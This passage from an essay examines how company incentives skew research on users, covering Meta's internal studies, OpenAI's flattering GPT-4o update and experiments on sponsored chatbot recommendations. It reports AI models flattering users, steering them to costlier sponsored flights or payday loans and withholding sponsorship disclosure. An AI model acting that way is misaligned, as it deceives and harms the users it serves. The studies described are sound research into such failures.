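About half of these false results favour the new version, so a team that checks its results ten times and stops only when they look good has about a 10% chance of announcing a benefit that doesn't exist, instead of 2.5%. In the earlier example of 40 useless tests of the assistant's messages, about four would appear to succeed instead of one.

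A team can avoid the extra risk by fixing the length of a test in advance, or by using a stricter threshold that allows for repeated looks at the results. With either method, the team may have to wait longer for an answer or may miss a small but real benefit.

A team that wants the truth will still stop a test early if it doesn't know the statistics or is short of time, so stopping early doesn't show bad faith.

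Stopping a test early can be sensible in business. If a company is choosing between two button colours and the winner is really no better than the loser, it has lost almost nothing. The same standard is too loose when a developer uses a finding to override users' choices. For example, a developer might conclude from a test that its messages benefit users, and keep sending them to people who switched them off. If the benefit isn't real, those people will keep getting messages they didn't want, and they had no say in how long the test ran.

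### Mistakes that make money

eBay's mistake cost it money, so the company had a reason to find it eventually. The developer may have no such reason, since it earns more when people keep receiving messages. Suppose its tests show correctly that the messages bring in revenue. The belief that users are also glad to get them is a further step, and if that belief is wrong, the revenue is still there. Only a user's annoyance that leads to cancellations will show up in the accounts, and possibly not for a year. A company's interest in accuracy protects users only where misjudging them costs the company something.

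The evidence is strongest for the analyst's belief. Experiments with random assignment found bias in private judgements, including some experiments that paid participants for accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the team, because Rao and Simonov could only infer managers' incentives from what companies bought. Neither the experiments nor the eBay case tests whether companies mislead the public about what their users want. eBay's researchers published a result that reflected badly on its marketing but didn't make its service look bad to customers.

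The objection about accuracy was not about public claims. When the developer tells users or a regulator that people are glad to get the messages, it is trying to persuade them, as a drug company tries to persuade its audience when it chooses which trials to publish. The developer's spokesperson may sincerely believe the claim, having heard it from a manager who heard it from the team that built the messages. A company can also act on a welcome result before it has anyone to persuade, as OpenAI did when it released a ChatGPT update that had done well in A/B tests but proved too flattering.

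## Meta's research on its own users

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company learned about its users with what it told those users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is an exception because American school districts and states have sued it over harm to young people and obtained some of its internal research. The school districts' lawyers describe much of this research in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief arguing that their case should go to a jury.

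The lawyers had as much reason to quote damaging documents as a drug company has to publish flattering trials. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). The brief is therefore better evidence that Meta made certain findings and kept them to itself than of how typical they were.

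### What the internal surveys found

Several of the surveys measured what Meta called "problematic use". In Meta's definition, people had to feel guilty about using Facebook or unable to control it, and it also had to harm their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both had to happen "very often" or "all the time". The school districts' brief gives these results:

| Year | People surveyed | Finding | What Meta released |
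|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild | The 3.1%, as an upper bound |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use | Nothing |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users, in a study of 13- to 17-year-olds | One in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | Nothing until a whistleblower leaked it in 2021 |

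The 3.1% may be a fair estimate of severe cases, but it is hard to defend as an upper bound when the same study found milder problems in another 55%. Estimates also depend heavily on the definition. In the second survey, a further 11% of people said their lives were harmed very often but that they lacked control only "sometimes". Counting them would raise the total from 12.5% to 23.5%.

The lawyers also accuse Meta of publishing misleading figures on suicide and self-injury. Meta publicly reported that no more than 0.05% of content broke its rules on the subject. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had come across suicide or self-harm in the past week.

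Both figures could be accurate. Someone who sees 250 posts a day sees 1,750 a week, and 0.05% of those is about one post. Users may also have reported posts that didn't break the rules. But Meta published the share of content, and a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to see such a post needs the share of people who see one.

### Project Mercury

Surveys like these can't show whether Facebook causes the problems people report, because unhappy people may use it more. In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, later codenamed Project Mercury, to find out. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group kept using them. Working with the research firm Nielsen, they would combine surveys and records of what people did in the apps and on their phones. In internal documents, Meta called the design "of much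 higher quality" than outside research.

According to the school districts' brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in pilot tests reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, claiming that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased the answers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether that could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

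Stone said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) reports that he argued the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. He added that earlier public studies had found the same pattern.

This criticism of the pilot is reasonable. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, so researchers can't keep them blind to the treatment as they can in a drug trial, and expectations may influence how people say they feel. But researchers could have tested Stone's explanation by asking people beforehand what they expected. If only those who expected to feel better reported feeling better, he would probably be right. A month-long experiment could also have shown whether the improvement lasted.

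Meta's researchers later took part in a larger experiment with the same weakness. Reason (2025) describes a working paper on it with 27 authors, eight of them from Meta. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and the researchers paid some of them to deactivate their accounts. In Reason's reading, it found little evidence that social media hurts people. The paper shows that Meta didn't always keep such work secret, and it weakens the argument that this kind of experiment is too flawed to finish.

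The brief accuses Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew. In December 2020, a few months after the pilot, senators asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was associated with more signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta said no. The pilot didn't directly contradict that answer, because it was not a study of teenage girls. But in 2018 Meta had matched 20,000 users' survey answers to their activity on Facebook, which suggests it could have looked for such a link.

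### The lawyers and the long-term study

More documents became public in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science and a critic of the company, quotes some of the exchanges in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026).

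Meta's researchers wanted to work with the University of Chicago on a long-term study of young users' mental health, and complained that the legal department was trying to block or redesign it. One asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" The researchers also asked whether they could run a long-term study that wasn't specifically about Facebook or Instagram. They believed the lawyers would not approve a long-term study of any kind.

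Suppose that, out of 1,000 teenagers, Instagram makes 300 feel more supported and 200 feel worse about themselves. A study with only positive questions would find the 300 and miss the 200, even if everyone answered honestly and the analysis was correct. The researchers may have made the suggestion in earnest or out of exasperation, but they clearly thought it was more likely to be approved.

The study seems to have gone ahead anyway. The school districts' brief describes a "Meta & Youth Social Emotional Trends" study, apparently the same one, that began in 2023 after a legal dispute involving senior leaders was resolved. It followed 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. In early results, 37% reported low "attentiveness" on Instagram, a measure of unintended or habitual use, and 28% reported difficulty controlling their use. If this was the disputed study, the lawyers did not stop it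 or restrict it to positive questions, but Meta had not released the results when the districts filed their brief.

In other documents, as O'Connor describes them, staff compared possible survey questions. One, about "aligned interests", asked whether Meta and parents had the same or different interests in young people's mental health. Staff preferred it to a question about how effectively Meta was solving the problems on its platforms, because the latter required a "presumption of something wrong".

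The second question does assume that there are problems, so the objection to it is fair. But Meta already knew that its messages could shift answers to the first question. If it advertised its parental controls, more people might say that its interests matched parents' interests, even if nothing had changed for their children. Although the first question may be a good measure of Meta's reputation, it is a poor measure of young people's mental health.

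Meta also hoped to influence research by others. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) lists Meta's plans, which included working with the National Academies of Sciences on youth mental health. Meta wanted to "get credit" for proposing the assessment and to "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, it considered working with another group and making sure that evaluations of its product features were excluded. The effect would have been much like that of Coca-Cola's support for exercise research, since even a good study would have left the product out.

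### When legal advice affects research

In October 2025, Meta defended four documents from 2022 and 2023 by arguing that a company's lawyers are supposed to reduce its legal risk, and that advising caution about a study is not the same as suppressing it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce liability. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no findings had been deleted or destroyed.

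Courts have reached different conclusions. Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. Washington, D.C.'s highest court let the disclosure orders stand (Law360, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). But a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*).

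The dispute continued at a trial in August 2026, where jurors heard that lawyers had edited company documents to remove statistics on how often Instagram showed teenagers harmful content. MLex (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that Meta had intentionally withheld key information from regulators and others suing it.

Meta's lawyers had good reason to worry, because a company that studies harm creates evidence that it may have to hand over to its opponents in court. That same month, a judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over claims that the company had hidden harm to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't publish its user research,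 because a famous leak had shown him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it.

These arguments bear on whether anyone at Meta did wrong, but they don't make the published research more complete. If lawyers stop a study for sound legal reasons, its results are missing from the literature, just as they would be if the lawyers had meant to deceive people. Legal caution can therefore contribute to the funding effect without any fraud.

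### Six ways to influence the evidence

A year before the October documents appeared, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) described six ways technology companies can influence research on their products. Few of these ways require dishonest science.

| Mechanism | Example from Meta |
|---|---|
| Burying internal research | Staff alleged that it hid research on children's safety in virtual reality; Meta said any deletions protected minors' privacy |
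| Selective publication | It published a study of a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but apparently none of measures that failed |
| Design bias | Its researchers used looser statistical thresholds for benefits than a joint project with academics used for possible harms |
| Selective funding | It supported research on changing users' behaviour, which can draw attention away from the product |
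| Obstructing independent research | It shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and demanded that a university project stop collecting data on its advertisements |
| Selective access | It gave chosen academics data and experiments that others could not get |

Some of these examples rest on inference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues admit that outsiders can't know how many measures against hate speech Facebook tried before the one it published, though they suspect there were several. The October documents are more direct evidence, at least of design bias, because they show people discussing which questions would suit the company.

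Meta's researchers counted a benefit to well-being as statistically significant if p was below 0.1, meaning that a result at least that large would occur less than 10% of the time if there were no real effect. For a benefit to voter turnout, they used the conventional threshold of 0.05. But when Meta and outside academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

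In one of those experiments, people who deactivated Facebook became slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The raw p-value of 0.015 would have met either of the earlier thresholds, but the corrected value (q) was 0.076, above the new threshold of 0.05.

The correction is a sensible guard against chance findings. A common method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each one by the number of outcomes and divides the result by its rank. If 0.015 were the second-smallest p-value among ten outcomes, the corrected value would be 0.015 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.075.

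The choice of threshold can make a large difference. Suppose a platform has one real benefit and one real harm of the same size, each twice the standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance). A test that requires p below 0.1 would detect the benefit about 64% of the time. If the correction effectively requires p below 0.01 for the harm, the test would detect it only about 28% of the time. Readers would see more evidence of benefits than of harms even though the two were the same size.

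This example is weaker evidence against the 2020 team than it may seem. The team set its threshold in advance and published the full result. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* quotes the estimated reduction as 0.026 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.046. Munger also counts hundreds of comparisons in the paper and its appendices, so some correction was clearly necessary. Nieman Lab reports that Matthew Gentzkow, one of the academic authors, called the effect "not tiny". The main problem is that anyone comparing these studies would be judging benefits and harms by different standards, even if nobody planned it.

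### The 2020 election experiments

These experiments gave outside academics unusual access to Meta's platforms. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the work and chose colleagues who had taken part in an earlier data-sharing programme. Meta had to approve the experimental designs. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

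Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues published one of the experiments in July 2026. For three months around the election, they filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers to remove posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% in those feeds, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and political polarisation, changed measurably.

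They also found that such sources made up only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of this material, so the median doesn't show how uneven exposure was. They could count only the sources that fact-checkers had caught.

Another problem is that Facebook was not operating normally. From around early November 2020, Meta used 63 temporary measures to reduce falsehoods in everyone's feeds. A re-analysis of another experiment from the project, cited by UTS, estimated that the measures cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%.

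Suppose a person in Bergeron-Boutin's experiment would normally see 100 untrustworthy posts. Removing 70% of them would take away 70 posts. If the emergency measures had already cut the number to 76, removing 70% would take away only about 53. While the measures were in force, the experiment would therefore have tested a change about a quarter smaller than under normal conditions. This weakens the finding of no effect but probably doesn't overturn it.

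The measures matter more if someone uses the experiments to judge how Facebook normally works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to filters that factories install only while their pollution is being measured. The experiments did measure an unusually clean platform, but the comparison also suggests that Meta acted to influence the results. Meta's stated purpose was to limit falsehoods around an election, which would have been a good reason to act even without a study. The larger failing was that, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the measures and their effects were not disclosed when the research came out, so reviewers could not take them into account.

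The project's team had cited preregistration as assurance that it "didn't hide any of the results". Preregistration answers the suspicion that the team buried bad results, but not the complaint about the 63 measures, because a plan filed in advance can't stop a company from later changing its platform. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge limits on applying their results today. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, and they say exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably".

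### Honest research and a misleading record

The earlier experiments with lawyers and auditors showed that people with a stake can sincerely misjudge evidence. But many researchers at Meta reported results that their employer would not have liked. When the company published annotated versions of its leaked Instagram research in 2021, some of the researchers behind it complained that Meta was trying to discredit their work. The distortion seems to have come largely from decisions about what to ask, which studies to continue and which results to release.

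That doesn't show that Meta's internal research was unbiased. Lawyers looking for evidence against Meta would choose studies that found harm. A study that missed harm because an analyst wanted good news would be much less useful to them, and so less likely to appear in their brief.

The case still bears on the assistant whose developer keeps sending messages that users have switched off. The developer's analysts could report accurately that many of those users were annoyed. The developer could then drop the question from its next survey, cancel a longer test and publish only the average satisfaction of everyone who receives messages. Training the analysts to avoid bias would not help, because their report was already accurate.

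### Is the tobacco comparison fair?

O'Connor reports that academics who work with or receive money from technology companies have objected to the comparison with tobacco. Some point out that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers. Much of the internal record supports this, but these researchers can't publish a study that Meta keeps secret.

A stronger objection is that social media isn't harmful in the way cigarettes are. Smoking causes fatal diseases, while researchers still disagree about how much social media harms mental health. Hiding a one-week pilot study is also less serious than hiding proof that a product kills people. Most allegations about Meta's research concern missing studies and results, whereas the tobacco record also includes a published study that left out inconvenient data.

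The comparison can still be useful if it is about methods, because companies can hide a small harm the same way they hide a large one. Meta's unpublished research might help settle how large the harm is. It would be unfair to assume that the missing results are terrible, but Meta decides what to publish, so the lack of published evidence is not reassuring either.

The comparison has also led people to suspect academics who had nothing to do with Meta. The October documents describe a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media has damaged children's mental health. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Candice Odgers and the statistician Andrew Gelman both denied, after reports of the plan, that Meta had approached them about it. According to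 *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026), many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan. The documents show what Meta wanted academics to say, but they are not evidence that any particular critic of Haidt said it for Meta's benefit.

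## ChatGPT's flattering update and chatbots with sponsors

At Meta, most of the distortion seems to have happened after researchers reported their findings. In April 2025, OpenAI made a different mistake by reading too much into a test result. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users appeared to like the new version. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people too much.

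Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

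### How user ratings became part of the training

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

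The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

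An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the main signal. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a doubtful business. One possible answer is frank about the risks and another praises the user's courage. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60, while user ratings give them 0.60 and 0.90. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average:

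| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.685 | 0.645 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.69 |

If two teams each propose a change that adds 15 points of weight, each change will look harmless in its own test, but the two together will reward flattery. OpenAI likewise reports that its changes had looked beneficial individually, though it doesn't give the actual weights and calls this explanation an early assessment.

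In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before. It may have done so in some form, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, describes this feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

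### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and gave the best few to small groups of users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour also looked good.

The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. But one member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the *Times* that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

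OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and staff were still working on a test. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Without a test, OpenAI had to choose between encouraging numbers and its testers' impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

Complaints began almost at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model.

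The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who, like the people who press a thumbs-up button, aren't a random sample. Most users may have gone on liking HH, so the complaints don't prove that the A/B tests were wrong about what users liked. As far as anyone can tell, the tests measured approval accurately enough. OpenAI's error was to treat approval as a sign that the model was good for people.

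OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

The rollback was only a partial fix. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

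### Self-serving inference or ordinary mistake?

Releasing the model may well have been an ordinary mistake. OpenAI withdrew it within days, even though it had brought people back more often, and publicly described its own errors. An engineer with no stake in the company could also have chosen to release it, since trusting an experiment over colleagues' impressions is usually good practice. It also isn't obvious in advance that a signal for what users like would make a model worse.

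On the other hand, the evidence OpenAI trusted also suited its interests. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company, which needed growth to justify its valuation. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it was tracking return visits closely and had no launch test for flattery. A sponsored trial can have the same gap when it measures a drug's benefits carefully but leaves out a likely side effect.

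In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reportedly declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This came six months after the flattering update, so it can't explain the decision to release it.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. They often do, but OpenAI had reason to doubt the measure. It had worked with MIT on a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Either way, a return visit doesn't show that someone is doing well.

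An honest mistake can also be self-serving, so we need to ask whether OpenAI's interest influenced its conclusion. One way to find out is to look at a case where that interest pointed the other way. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. OpenAI had accepted a less appealing model for safety, which counts in its favour. But in October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and Turley complained in his message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

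The April decision was probably an ordinary error of judgement by people who believed their tests. OpenAI's commercial interest more likely influenced the company's earlier decisions about what to measure.

OpenAI has since studied some of the harm such errors could do. In November 2026 an employee gave the *Times* an internal document on how people use ChatGPT for life advice. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that such advice makes up about 15% of conversations, and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that Anthropic also acknowledges that its assistant can stoke tensions with overly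 categorical advice.

An earlier study that OpenAI chose to publish put conversations about relationships, feelings and personal reflections at only 1.9% and called this use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Nearly half of 15% is about 7%, but the gap is weak evidence of selective publication because the two studies used different categories at different times, and personal use may have grown in between. The leak does show that OpenAI's researchers were willing to look for an unwelcome result, and that the public learned of it from an employee.

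### What flattery does to the people who like it

OpenAI could not easily tell from the ratings it collected whether flattery had done any harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both ratings and harm in the same people.

They first measured how often 11 models flattered people. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the strangers had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

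Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the strangers' verdict. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. The table shows how the flattered group's average answers compared with the other group's:

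| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A company that ran this experiment as an A/B test would normally see only the last two rows and conclude that the flattering model was better. In the version of the paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and again find that a single flattering exchange made people less willing to take responsibility.

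The experiments measured what people intended to do, so nobody knows how many apologies were never made. In the second experiment, nobody independent judged the conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. This makes it harder to call the change in their beliefs a harm, but it doesn't affect the finding that participants rated a chatbot higher when it agreed with their side of a quarrel, the only side it had heard.

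### Why approval can differ from endorsement

Part of the problem is that someone who asks for help with an angry message rates the draft before sending it. Suppose 100 people receive a flattering draft and 80 approve, but 30 of those later regret sending it. Another 100 receive a more careful draft, which 70 approve and 5 later regret sending. The flattering draft gets more immediate approval, but only 50 people still approve of it later, compared with 65 for the careful draft. A company that collects only immediate ratings will choose the wrong draft.

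Users also can't rate flattery they don't notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering model as fair or objective about as often as they did the other model. The other person in the quarrel, who may suffer much of the harm, doesn't get to rate the answer.

The best evidence from real conversations comes from a developer's study of its own product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at Anthropic, used automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, to find exchanges that might leave users "disempowered". Disempowered users, in this study's sense, hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Examples include a user who asks whether a partner is abusive and accepts Claude's confident verdict, and one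 who sends a romantic message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer and can serve as a reward signal in training. Although Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score.

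The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because researchers reading a single conversation can rarely see what the user did next. In about 50 instances, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, and most kept believing them. A measure based on users' regret would therefore miss some of the worst cases, as would a survey asking people a month later whether they were satisfied.

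Sharma and colleagues mention a more generous reading of the high ratings, which is that some people may truly want to hand over their decisions. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *LLMs as Oracles*. They analysed about 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and showed each person how often they had let an AI model settle subjective personal questions. People were often unaware that they did this and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. The group was small, though, and people may feel embarrassed by almost any record of how much they rely on a machine.

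Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, however well intended the substitution. It would therefore be dangerous for a developer to conclude from these findings that users don't know what is good for them and the assistant should decide. The findings also weaken the case for the unwanted messages in the earlier example, because that case rests largely on quick reactions such as opening a message. A person who looks for the setting and turns the messages off has at least thought about them as a whole.

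### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted ChatGPT to flatter people into bad decisions. Advertising creates a more direct conflict of interest, because a sponsor pays for the assistant to favour one option. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how models behave when a company's interests conflict with a user's.

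Wu and colleagues gave 23 models from seven developers the role of a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour certain airlines, which paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar flight at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular brand couldn't explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

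Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and many then failed to mention that it was sponsored:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship after raising an unrequested flight |
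|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The two columns give almost opposite rankings. Grok pushed the sponsor hardest but was the most open about it, while Claude resisted most often and almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Comparing the models on only one measure could make either look the most trustworthy. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves in any model's answers.

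Some recommendations could harm users. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may be out of date. The experiment also used invented prompts and doesn't show how ChatGPT's actual advertising works.

### Obeying a sponsor and misjudging a user

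An assistant that recommends the expensive flight may have misjudged what the user wants, or it may be following the sponsor's request despite having a good idea of what the user wants. The recommendation looks the same either way. Wu and colleagues separated some of the influences with a second version of the test, in which they told the models how much money the user had and how large the commission was. They described each model's choices with an equation, which in simplified form is

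log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* − *β* × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + *γ* × commission

Here *α* is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor regardless of the user's cost or the company's gain, *β* is how much it responds to the user's cost, and *γ* is how much it responds to the company's gain. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, that is 37.5% of the wealth of a user with $2,000 but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000. A model with a high *β* would be much less likely to recommend the flight to the first user than to the second.

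Most models had a moderate or high *α* and responded to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, although a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time can hardly do so more often. This pattern looks more like compliance with a request than an attempt to maximise the company's profit.

Misjudgement of what users wanted doesn't explain all of the results. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one in 21% of cases on average, which no plausible view of that user's wishes would support.

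Another study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), found something similar. It compared chatbots that merely included sponsored books with chatbots instructed to persuade people to buy them. The first group described sponsored and other books in nearly identical language. The second group used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books, by 96 percentage points, and added caveats and warnings to the others.

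Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten newer open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly when asked. This is encouraging, but asking for a table protects only users who suspect a problem. Maier and colleagues also don't expect comparison shopping to solve the payday loan problem, and both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in every one of 200 trials.

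An operator's instruction to favour the user didn't always work. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in all but one condition, frequently more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't establish why, so an operator would have to test such an instruction before relying on it.

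The two explanations can also work together, when a reasonable guess about the user makes it easier to favor the sponsor. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The models may have inferred that richer people mind the price less, which is often true. But the flights were otherwise similar, so even a rich user had no reason to pay double.

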